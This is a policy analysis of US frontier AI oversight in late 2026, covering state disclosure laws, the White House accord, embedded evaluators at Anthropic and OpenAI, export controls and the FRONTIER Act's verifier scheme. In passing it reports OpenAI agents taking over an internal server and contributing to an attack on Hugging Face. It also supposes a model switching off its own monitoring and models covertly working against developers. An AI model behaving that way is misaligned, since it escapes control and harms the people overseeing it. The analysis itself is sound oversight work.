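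California Attorney General Rob Bonta served OpenAI with a subpoena around the beginning of October, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). His complaint accuses OpenAI of responding with little more than public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages, according to a CyberScoop report relayed by The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. Congressional committees should expect similar resistance to their own subpoenas.

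On August 2, 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce its rules for general-purpose models, and it sent its first requests for information that month. It does not seem to have issued any findings or fines since then, and the companies' answers are not public.

### Does a patchwork of state laws burden developers?

Jacobs reports in *California becomes first state to require AI companies to disclose safety protocols* that Senator Ted Cruz has called a patchwork of state AI standards "cataclysmic". Some lawyers use milder terms. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) describe an "emerging patchwork" in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, and the law firm Wiley, in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), calls New York's law "another unique state standard", citing its 72-hour deadline.

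The frontier safety statutes give this argument little support. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* points out that New York and California require identical frameworks and model reports, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds the same core template in California, New York and Illinois. A developer that reports every qualifying incident to all three states within 72 hours meets every ordinary deadline. It must also register in New York every two years and in Illinois every year, pay a share of both states' administrative costs, and commission the audit Illinois requires, all of which a company with more than $500 million in revenue can afford.

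OpenAI and Anthropic both approved of the Illinois law, according to Fisher Phillips' *Strict AI Safety Rules Coming to Illinois*. Their support also suggests that the law's burden is tolerable, but it doesn't show that the law is adequate, since they may prefer it to stricter rules.

Under their disclosure laws, California and New York may let a developer follow an equivalent federal rule on incident reporting instead of the state's. Illinois must do so, but only if the federal rule also requires comparable outside audits.

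The argument for overriding the state laws could become stronger. New York's new oversight office can add reporting requirements, and California may soon write its own safety standards. If California and Illinois recognized different auditors, a developer might have to pay for two audits of the same documents. Cruz also worries about state AI laws in general, which cover subjects such as deepfakes and children's chatbots and differ from one another much more than the frontier safety laws do. Anyone who wants to override the frontier safety laws should have to identify a conflict between them, and so far there are almost none.

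### Do states supply the only binding rules?

When Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, he said that Congress and the president should be passing similar laws but had been unwilling to, according to Capitol News Illinois. Supporters of state regulation often go further and claim that only the states have binding rules for frontier developers.

No federal law requires AI developers to publish a safety framework or report an AI incident. Within the United States, only states impose those duties, and until January only California did. But other binding laws apply to the same companies. Anthropic can face shareholder suits over its prospectus, anyone who knowingly lies to a congressional committee can be prosecuted, and California is suing OpenAI under laws that don't mention AI. American developers that sell in Europe must also follow EU rules.

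The state duties are weaker than they sound because each company writes the framework it has to follow. California's SB 53 also does not apply where federal law preempts it. Supporters would have a stronger case if they said that without the state laws, nobody in the United States would have a general duty to tell the government about risks from frontier AI.

### Which disclosures would warn a legislator?

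A legislator judging an AGI forecast wants to know what developers' newest models can do, preferably before release. Most of what these laws require does not provide this information.

| Disclosure | What it could tell a legislator | When |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Which capabilities a company considers dangerous, but not how close they are | Before the capabilities arrive |
| Report on a new model | Summaries of risk assessments and their results | At release |
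| Summary of risk from internal use | Dangers from models the public has not seen | About every three months |
| Incident report | That something has already gone badly wrong | Days after discovery |
| Employee's report | Warnings that management may have ignored | At any time |
| Illinois audit | Whether the company followed its procedures | From 2028 |
| State registration | Who owns the company and whom to call | Every one or two years |
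| EU notice of a model above 10^25 operations | That a very large model exists or is on the way | Within two weeks of the company knowing |

The summaries of internal-use risk are the most valuable of these, because they can cover a model months before customers see it. But none of the state laws defines "internal use", so it is unclear whether testing counts. California also lets a developer replace the three-month schedule with another "reasonable" one it chooses, while New York's office has to agree to any change.

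Congress may be able to see some of this material without passing a law. The RAISE Act lets New York's office share incident reports and internal-use summaries with other government bodies at its discretion. California can send the federal government incident reports and employees' reports, but its statute does not mention sharing the internal-use summaries. From January, a committee could therefore ask New York first and offer to keep the documents confidential.

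California, New York and Illinois forbid frontier developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models. The rule doesn't require an oath or proof that the speaker knew the statement was false, so as written it could cover an executive's essay or television interview. It exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. That would protect an honest, reasonable forecast that turned out to be wrong, but not a company that publicly called a model safe while holding test results that showed otherwise.

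None of the state laws requires a developer to disclose when it expects to reach AGI, how much of its research AI now does, or how quickly its unreleased models are improving. A company could comply with all of them and still surprise Congress with a system that does most of its own research, so committees will have to request those figures themselves.

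## The White House accord and testing by agreement

The Trump administration has tried to learn about unreleased models by asking developers to cooperate. In June 2026 the president invited them to submit powerful models for secret government tests, and in September six companies promised to let outsiders check their safety controls. Independent researchers now work inside Anthropic, and others are starting at OpenAI. No American statute has yet placed independent researchers inside a developer. But the companies decide most of what those researchers see, and Congress has no right to the results.

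### Government testing before release

On June 2, Trump signed an executive order on AI and security. It gave federal agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for testing a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models", according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*.

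Developers can ask officials whether a model they are building is likely to be covered, and can give the government early access to it for up to 30 days. This is voluntary, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* quotes a clause that rules out using the order to create "mandatory governmental licensing".

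Secrecy makes sense for these tests. A published hacking test could show criminals which model to use, and developers could train their models on the questions. But secrecy also prevents the public from finding out what threshold the NSA uses, and only congressional aides with security clearances can check it.

Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) says the order, though voluntary, could become a foundation for more substantial federal oversight. That depends on whether developers use it, and little information about their use is public. According to Lau and colleagues, the White House had sent a draft of the framework to the leading developers for comment by late July but had published nothing by the end of the month. The new committees should ask for the final version and a list of the models that companies have submitted.

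The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, does similar work by contract. It began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute. In August 2024 it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test major new models before and after release. In May 2026 several more companies, including Google and Microsoft, agreed to give the federal government access to their models for national security purposes.

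CAISI looks fragile. Its director, Chris Fall, left in July after three months, and the head of its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), took over temporarily. The June order gives NIST's head a role in designing the classified tests but lets the NSA decide which models are covered, according to Alston & Bird.

The order's tests cover only cyberattacks. They might show that a model is dangerous but would provide little evidence of how much AI research it can do, which the shortest AGI timelines depend on.

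### What the companies signed

On September 29, leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI joined Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that Sam Altman signed for OpenAI, while other reports name the company's president, Greg Brockman.

The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes most of the commitments. Each company promised to:

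- monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and make sure they do not hack into systems;
- give an internal team the job of checking that this monitoring works;
- have an independent external "auditor or evaluator" check it too;
- put an independent committee of its board in charge of the whole process.

These commitments are sensible, but a company has a lot of freedom in how it meets them. The accord sets no common testing method and creates no government-appointed auditor, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. A company can therefore choose its own evaluator and, within the accord's broad terms, what to have evaluated.

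Each company's own board committee is mainly responsible for oversight. Trump also said he would name someone to oversee the accord. On October 4 he chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force", Gizmodo reported. Clayton's power over the companies in this role is unclear.

The accord has no penalty for a breach. Trump called it "morally binding", and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Other laws might still apply. The Federal Trade Commission can treat a broken public promise as a deceptive business practice, and Anthropic's shareholders might sue if the company misled them about its audits. Both routes are slow, and someone outside the company would first have to discover the breach.

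The accord's most useful sentence for legislators may be its concession that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". A committee could ask each signatory which steps it would accept as legal duties and why it would refuse the others.

On the day of the signing, Trump also ordered agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" where the law allows, and to propose a federal definition of the new term within 60 days. The new wording makes testimony harder to interpret, because an official who says superintelligence has arrived may now mean an ordinary chatbot.

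### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic

The accord's promise of outside assessment overlaps with an earlier one. On September 12, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators with nearly the same access as an employee. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on October 15. Six METR employees received office space, company computers and access to internal tools similar to what Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams have. Anthropic's staff can share information with them as they would with a colleague working on alignment risk, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

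METR cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture (their internal design). Anthropic worries that architectural details could leak because evaluators may also work with its competitors (Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*). The company says it will generally try to share these details when an assessment needs them.

METR may publish its findings on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and the company cannot veto them. Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks they were justified. Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing part of the company's August risk report, needs approval to publish, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

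Even narrow categories can hide a lot, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's November report showed. But METR was free to disclose how much had been redacted, so readers could at least tell how much they were taking on trust.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which examiners work inside the largest banks. Jacob Krell, a security consultant, thinks the comparison counts against the company. Banks host large teams with decades of practice, he says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, whereas "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expects the six to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. A bigger difference is that bank examiners work for a regulator, so a bank cannot choose or dismiss them and has to answer their questions.

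### OpenAI's narrower version

OpenAI announced its first embedded assessments on November 16, with four outside groups. The table compares them with Anthropic's arrangement.

| Evaluator | What it examines | What it can see | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Roughly what Anthropic's risk-assessment teams see | Its findings, after narrow redactions |
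| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | Two reports, after redactions |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning | Samples of the model and records from that run | Its findings, after redactions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models, and selected tests and records | Findings on released models only, after redactions |
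| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | The internal workings of models | Some findings, though it works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

This work is useful, but it isn't what Altman promised. Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, and Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If Apollo's team is approached by someone OpenAI has not pre-approved, it must involve the company before any substantial conversation.

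Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a model switched off its own monitoring. If OpenAI declines to confirm this and Apollo can find no other evidence, Apollo can report only that OpenAI declined and how that limits its conclusions.

Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired objected to the terms. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the outside groups that investigated the Hugging Face breach. He called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Korbak may well be angry with his former employer. Transluce, however, has every reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI, and it still writes in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is "not comparable"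 to an employee's.

OpenAI told NPR that embedded assessment has no agreed standards yet and that it expects its relationships with assessors to deepen. It has agreed in principle to give Transluce broader access early in 2027. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI describes the assessments as supporting its commitments under the White House accord. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi finds this plausible but adds that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. OpenAI could therefore be keeping its promise to the president while breaking the stronger promise its chief executive made to the public.

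The most worrying term bars Transluce from publishing results about internal-only models. If Transluce found that another unreleased model behaved like the one that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, it could tell OpenAI but not the public.

### Who pays, and who hears the results

METR takes no money from AI companies and relies on donations and public bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. Transluce isn't accepting payment for its pilot, though OpenAI is covering computing costs.

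Other evaluators are less independent. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not depend financially on the company they assess. But one of Anthropic's evaluators is the consulting firm Accenture, and Tom's Hardware reports that the two companies have each committed at least $1 billion to developing new safeguards together. Accenture could do good technical work, but a committee should not treat its approval of Anthropic as independent evidence.

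Even unpaid evaluators need a developer's permission for further access. OpenAI must approve each person Transluce sends and decides whether to grant its requests for more access. Transluce will publish its requests and which ones OpenAI refused, which gives OpenAI some reason to approve more of them.

The published terms do not appear to require any of these evaluators to tell Congress or a regulator what they find. Transluce will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Its pilot began in early December and should finish in mid-January, so the new congressional committees could ask OpenAI for the unredacted report almost as soon as they organize. They could subpoena it if necessary, since a private confidentiality agreement does not normally excuse anyone from complying.

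### Stopping a model with export controls

The administration used a much stronger power against Anthropic in the summer, when the Commerce Department placed export controls on two of the company's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. CAISI's director took part in talks between Anthropic and the government in June about restoring access, and the administration lifted the controls around the end of that month. Lau and colleagues describe a standoff that affected AI politics in Washington and abroad, but they do not explain the legal basis for the controls or what Anthropic agreed to in exchange for their removal.

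Congress designed export controls to keep weapons and sensitive technology away from foreign adversaries. The Commerce Department can require a license before a company sends controlled technology abroad. The rules can also treat sharing that technology with a foreign national inside the United States as an export. A developer with customers in many countries and foreign engineers on its staff might find it easier to withdraw a model than to sort its users by nationality.

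The government may have had good reasons to act. At a House hearing on June 4, Andy Ogles, the subcommittee's Republican chairman, said that the most advanced model of this kind had been too dangerous to release publicly, so its developer had shared it with about 50 large companies to help them fix security flaws (Hendrix (2026), in *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*). Keeping such a model from foreign intelligence services is close to the original purpose of export controls.

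But the administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic over the Pentagon's use of its models. Without published criteria, outsiders cannot tell whether the controls were a precaution or a punishment. Anthropic would have had few ways to challenge them, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most such decisions from the usual court review of agency action.

Export controls are also poorly suited to many of the dangers AI developers describe. They don't prevent a company from training a model or letting its American staff use it. They would have done little about the Hugging Face breach, which began in OpenAI's own tests.

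The episode probably left developers less free to decline the government's voluntary testing. A developer deciding whether to hand over a model for 30 days now knows that the Commerce Department can restrict the model if relations go badly. This may encourage cooperation, but it gives officials leverage that no law on AI safety defines or limits.

Congress can find out more without passing a law. The 2018 act requires the Commerce Department to give information it obtains under the act to a committee with jurisdiction if the chair or senior minority member asks. If the department relied on that act, the Senate Banking Committee or the House Foreign Affairs Committee could request the file on Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

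### What a statute would need to fix

Voluntary arrangements have been much faster than legislation. Anthropic announced METR's access 33 days after Amodei's pledge, whereas the outside audits that Illinois requires don't begin until 2028. Companies can also revise the terms as everyone learns what evaluators need, and government testers can do classified work that a public audit could not include. METR's voluntary access produced the best independent evidence so far on whether AI is speeding up AI research. A badly written law could lose some of these advantages.

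The main weakness of testing by agreement is that a company can withdraw. It has the strongest reason to do so when evaluators are about to find something serious, which is when the public most needs the evaluators to stay. Amodei now wants the law to require embedded evaluators, but until it does, any developer can narrow its program, as OpenAI appears to have done.

A government tester that ran one investigation a week the size of METR's Hugging Face inquiry, at about $400,000 each, would spend about $21 million a year on model use alone. Congress could require developers to give the tester free access to their models, and could fund the testers' salaries for several years at a time so that one year's budget cuts could not close the office. It could attach both provisions to a spending bill, which Trump would find harder to veto than a separate AI bill.

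The law should give evaluators access to models that a company uses only internally, as well as test results, incident logs and relevant staff messages. Evaluators also need to interview employees without the company choosing whom they meet. They should be able to check whether a developer follows its own safety framework, not just whether a particular test works. An exception for model architecture seems reasonable if a developer has to justify it each time.

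Developers should not choose their own examiners. In July, Bloomberg reported that the White House was considering a watchdog modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that polices brokerage firms and is funded by them. Industry funding would be acceptable under such a model as long as no developer could choose or dismiss its examiners.

Evaluators need protection from the White House too. The June order lets officials help developers select "trusted partners" who receive early access to powerful models. A&O Shearman points out that the order provides no criteria for choosing them. Early access would be valuable to a bank or a security company, so an administration could use it to reward friends. A statute should set criteria for selecting partners and restricting models, and require officials to give written reasons for each decision.

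Evaluators should send their full findings confidentially to designated congressional committees and publish a shorter version. The intelligence committees could receive the classified test results. The law should also protect evaluators who speak to Congress without a developer's permission. It should require officials to notify the committees within a few days when a company refuses access or the government restricts a model. Under that requirement, Congress would have learned during the standoff why the Commerce Department had restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and what it wanted from Anthropic before lifting the controls.

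## The FRONTIER Act: disclosure and outside audit in one federal law

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), now before the House, would make much of this voluntary checking compulsory. Frontier developers would have to report incidents and publish safety information, and government-licensed verifiers would continuously review the largest ones. The bill would also permanently stop states from setting their own rules on the same subjects. Its verification scheme goes further than anything the states have enacted, but it would start late, and an unwilling administration could prevent it from starting.

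### From a 269-page draft to a stalled bill

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-CA) and Lori Trahan (D-MA) released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. It covered research funding, cybersecurity and job training as well as frontier models. Two technology trade groups supported it, while the co-chairs of a House commission on AI said it "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue" (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*).

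*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the 269-page draft was split into 11 bills because it could have gone to as many as eight committees. The House Science Committee approved the ones it received, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. Obernolte introduced the frontier safety provisions as the FRONTIER Act on July 23. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the bill went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, with a second referral to Science.

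Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic co-sponsor, pushed for a committee vote in September and wanted to add language on containing models after the Hugging Face breach (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote on a combined package in December. As of December 4, neither seems to have happened. Politico reported in November that Trahan was rewriting the bill and might advance it without Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes (Lau and colleagues). The rewritten text does not appear to be public.

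The introduced bill had 11 co-sponsors from both parties by mid-November, according to Crowell & Moring. It will expire with this Congress in early January, so its supporters will have to reintroduce it. The new House majority can pass whichever version it prefers. In the Senate, Democrats will be about four votes short of the 60 needed to end debate on most bills, and the president could veto the bill. Some Republican support seems possible. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee until January, hopes the parties can find "common ground on addressing catastrophic risk" (WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*). Trahan would probably find Republican votes in the Senate harder to win without a Republican co-author.

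### Who would owe what

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced in the House of Representatives, uses the state laws' compute threshold of 10^26 operations and then sorts developers into tiers by revenue and spending. Developers in each tier also have the duties of the tiers above it in the table.

| Tier | Test, over the previous three years | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has begun training a model above the compute threshold | A public report on each new model at release; incident reports |
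| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion spent on developing AI | A published safety framework; a yearly compliance audit; summaries of risk from internal use, normally every three months |
| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion spent on developing AI | Continuous assessment by a licensed verifier |

Counting spending is an improvement on the states' test, which counts only revenue. But a laboratory with under $50 million in revenue over three years would stay in the lowest tier however much it spent. If it never released a model, it would only have to send the government incident reports. The Act would at least allow it to be fined for hiding an incident, which the state laws do not.

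A more serious mistake is that the official running the program could raise the compute threshold but never lower it. As training becomes more efficient, a threshold that can only rise will miss a growing number of dangerous models. Changing "increase" to "adjust" in the bill would fix this.

Unlike the states, the federal government would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, so a vague framework might not comply. A company would still have 30 days after weakening its framework to publish a justification.

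The bill's duty to report incidents is considerably stronger than that of the state laws, which count stolen model weights or a loss of control only if someone dies or is injured. The bill drops that condition. OpenAI's discovery on July 5 that its agents had taken over an internal server would probably have qualified as a loss of control, although the bill doesn't define the phrase. The company would then have had 72 hours to report it, a deadline that fell before the attack on Hugging Face began.

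Fines for breaking the disclosure rules could reach $1 million per violation per day. The U.S. attorney general could sue to collect them, and so could any state attorney general who had signed up to receive the reports. But a federal suit would pause a state's suit over the same violation, so a U.S. attorney general who wanted to protect a company could file a weak case and let it drag on.

### How outside verification would work

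The yearly compliance audit checks whether a developer follows its own framework. What the bill calls independent verification organizations would have the harder job of judging whether the framework and the developer's practices are good enough.

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license them. An applicant would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan describing its tests, how it will keep them up to date and who will carry them out. Before granting a license, the Under Secretary would have to find every part of the plan adequate to ensure that the models it assesses are acceptably safe, which, taken literally, is more than any tester could promise.

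Each very large developer would then "retain" a licensed verifier, which presumably means choosing and paying it. The bill bars the compliance auditor from having a financial interest in the company or accepting a fee that depends on the result. It sets no such limits for verifiers and leaves their conflicts of interest to the Under Secretary's regulations.

The verifier could demand unredacted records, access to systems and interviews with staff, including for models the company uses only internally. This is far more than OpenAI has given its four outside groups. The developer could impose reasonable security rules, and the verifier's report would have to disclose any significant limit on what it saw.

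The verifier would apply a standard called "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation for a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. Suppose, hypothetically, that a model is expected to bring $50 billion in benefits and has a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $10 billion, so the model passes. At a 6% chance, the expected loss is $60 billion and it fails. There is no accepted way to tell a 1% risk from a 6% risk, as the witnesses in New York showed. The bill doesn't specify how sure the verifier must be. It calls for a signed professional judgment and leaves the minimum requirements for assessments to regulation.

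This standard also gives companies a reason to exaggerate their models' benefits, because it allows more risk when the expected benefits are greater. An executive who forecasts AGI and a cure for cancer next year has an argument for weaker safeguards. Congress could instead set a maximum acceptable risk. If it keeps the comparison with benefits, it should require the verifier to estimate those benefits without relying on the company's forecasts.

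The verifier would report at least every six months to the government and the developer at the same time, which makes it harder for the developer to get a finding softened before officials see it. The developer would have 14 days to say what it will fix, and the verifier would then have seven days to say whether that is enough. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy. If new information overturned an earlier finding that the developer's safeguards were adequate, the verifier would have to report that within seven days.

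The Under Secretary would have to revoke the license of a verifier that misled officials about its plan, lost its independence, let its methods become obsolete or approved models that turned out not to meet the standard. In the last case, a verifier could keep its license by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended adequate fixes that the developer ignored.

Under the bill as introduced, a developer could be fined for refusing access or filing a misleading report, but not for failing its assessment or running an unacceptable risk. If a verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend the model. For lesser failures, the Under Secretary might be able to require fixes by regulation, though the wording is unclear. ARI, an advocacy group, objects that the bill lets developers decide whether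 to release a dangerous model. That is largely right, except when the danger is imminent.

### When a company pays its own examiner

Credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis show what can go wrong. Banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and could switch to a more generous one. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's rated triple-A in 2006 were later downgraded. Moody's erred partly for other reasons, including poor assumptions about house prices, but it also had little financial incentive to examine the securities more closely.

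AI verifiers could be even more dependent on their clients. Probably fewer than ten companies would qualify for the top tier, so a verifier that lost one of them might lose much of its income. The bill as introduced does not stop a developer from replacing a strict verifier with a lenient one.

Andrew Freedman, the chief executive of Fathom, which promotes this model, argues that AI moves too fast for fixed rules and that "a competitive market of independent verifiers" accountable for real outcomes would keep up. His argument is weaker for catastrophes, which are rare enough that a lax verifier could collect fees for years before anyone found out. The bill also makes verifiers immune from lawsuits over catastrophic harm, unless a victim can prove by clear and convincing evidence that willful misconduct caused death or serious injury.

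The threat of losing a license may distort reports in the other direction. A verifier would keep its license if it had warned of a failure, so it would have a reason to warn of everything, much as companies do in a share prospectus. Officials would then have to work out which of 60 listed weaknesses seriously concerned the verifier.

As remedies, the bill would let the Under Secretary order an extra assessment to check a verifier's findings, and would have the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, report every year on whether verifiers were really independent. A stronger remedy would be for the government to assign verifiers. In 2010 the Senate voted to do this for credit ratings, but the final law left the decision to the SEC, which studied the idea and never adopted it.

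Pollution auditing provides good evidence for this approach. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in Gujarat, India, in which auditors were assigned to factories at random, paid from a common fund and had some of their readings rechecked. The auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution. Rechecking would work less well for AI, because catastrophic risk is much harder to remeasure than smoke. But assigning verifiers and paying them from a common fund would still remove their fear of losing a client. If only two or three organizations qualify for a license, Congress could at least give each a fixed term and require the Under Secretary's consent before a company dismisses one.

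Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, doubts that outside testers can replace government reviews, because they lack capacity and security clearances (MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*). He has a point about classified work, but clearances matter less for judging whether a company follows sound safety practices.

The office supervising the verifiers might be weak too. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the bill establishes the office in a single line of its definitions. The bill gives the office 180 days to write several sets of rules but no money beyond registration fees. The June draft relied on CAISI and would have authorized $100 million a year for CAISI, compared with $15 million now, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026).

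Most worryingly, very large developers would not need a verifier until a year after the Under Secretary licensed the first one able to take on a client. The Commerce Secretary appoints the Under Secretary, and the president prefers self-policing. An administration could postpone the bill's strongest duty indefinitely by licensing nobody. Congress could prevent this by setting a date after which developers must hire an assessor who meets minimum statutory qualifications, even if no one has a license.

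### What states would give up

The three versions of the proposal treat state law very differently.

| | June draft | Bill as introduced | Reported rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| State laws blocked | Those specifically regulating the development of AI models | Those adding duties on disclosure, outside audits or incident reports related to catastrophic risk | Only those less strict than the federal law |
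| Duration | Three years unless renewed | Permanent | Not reported |
| Do the federal duties expire? | Disclosure and audit duties expire after three years unless renewed | No | Not reported |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None | Not reported |

Between June and July, the FRONTIER Act's preemption clause became narrower but permanent. The office of Rep. Lori Trahan had said that the draft would preempt a California law requiring summaries of training data, which has little to do with catastrophes. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had criticized the draft, now backs the bill because of the narrower wording, according to Trahan's office.

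Making preemption permanent removed a useful safeguard. Under the draft, preemption and the main federal duties would have expired together after three years (Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026)), forcing both sides to renegotiate. Under the introduced bill, states would permanently lose their powers in exchange for federal duties that a later administration could neglect.

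The state duties would also end before their federal replacements were ready. ARI notes that preemption would take effect immediately, while the market for verifiers would take years to develop. Even the federal duty to publish a safety framework would not begin for a year. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws as those to be preempted, so for that year a developer might have no legally binding framework. Congress could easily close this gap by keeping each state duty in force until the matching federal one begins.

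The act would also preempt state disclosure and audit duties about catastrophic risk from any AI model, even though the federal duties would apply only above the compute threshold. If a dangerous model needed only 10^25 operations in 2028, states could not regulate its developer on these subjects, and the Under Secretary could not lower the threshold to cover it.

Some state powers would survive. California could still sue OpenAI under its general nuisance and business laws. California's protection for employees who report dangers might survive too, because the bill's list of blocked subjects does not include retaliation. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a critique of the bill, calls it odd that the bill would let anyone report an incident confidentially to the Under Secretary but would not protect an employee who did so from being fired.

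Obernolte wants a uniform national standard to prevent a patchwork of state rules (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*). Trahan's reported rewrite would give up most of that uniformity by letting any state demand more, which may explain why he has not joined it. Companies would lose the real benefit of uniform rules, but the existing frontier safety laws hardly conflict yet, so there is little need for permanent preemption. The rewrite's approach is better on present evidence. If it loses too many Republican votes, a reasonable compromise would be to delay full preemption until licensed verifiers are working inside the largest companies.

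### One claim, run through both versions

Suppose a very large developer announces in a blog post that AI now does a quarter of its research, much as Anthropic did in September. The introduced bill doesn't specifically require a company to disclose this figure. Exaggerating it in the post wouldn't break the bill's rule against false statements, which covers only knowing falsehoods in the reports that accompany new models. The state laws have a broader rule against misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the bill might block it.

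Officials could still learn about the research indirectly. The company might mention it in a quarterly summary if it thought automated research created a catastrophic risk. A verifier could also ask how the company calculated the figure and examine a sample of the work. The verifier would have good reason to do so if, for example, models were writing the monitoring software for their successors.

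If the bill becomes law on March 1, 2027, and the first verifier gets its license on January 1, 2028, the developer would have until January 1, 2029, to retain one, and the first report could arrive as late as July 2029. Kokotajlo gave roughly even odds of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028, so the first compulsory assessment could easily come too late to warn of it.

| | Introduced text | Reported rewrite |
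|---|---|---|
| Who would learn of it? | A verifier that asks; the Commerce Department, if the company or verifier sees a catastrophic risk | Probably an auditor and the department; perhaps the public |
| When? | Possibly in a quarterly summary from late 2027; in a verifier's report by mid-2029 | Not reported |
| With what evidence? | The company's summary, then any records the verifier requests | An audit, of unknown scope |
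| Who could act? | The Under Secretary could order another assessment; federal and state attorneys general could sue over missing reports | Probably the same officials, with a specific disclosure duty to enforce |

Congress is missing from the table because the introduced bill would send it only a yearly, anonymized summary of incidents, notices of emergency orders, and the reports on verifiers. A committee that wanted the research figure would have to request the verifier's report from the department. The bill exempts these reports from public records requests, but that exemption doesn't apply to Congress.

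Whether the rewrite would do better depends on how it defines recursive self-improvement. Lau and colleagues describe the term as AI helping to build new models "with little human involvement". People supervised all the work that Claude led at Anthropic, so a company in the same position could say it had nothing to disclose, and might keep saying so until supervision had become a formality. A framework by Senator Maria Cantwell has a similar weakness, because it would require developers to report "unsafe" self-improvement but leave them to judge what is unsafe.

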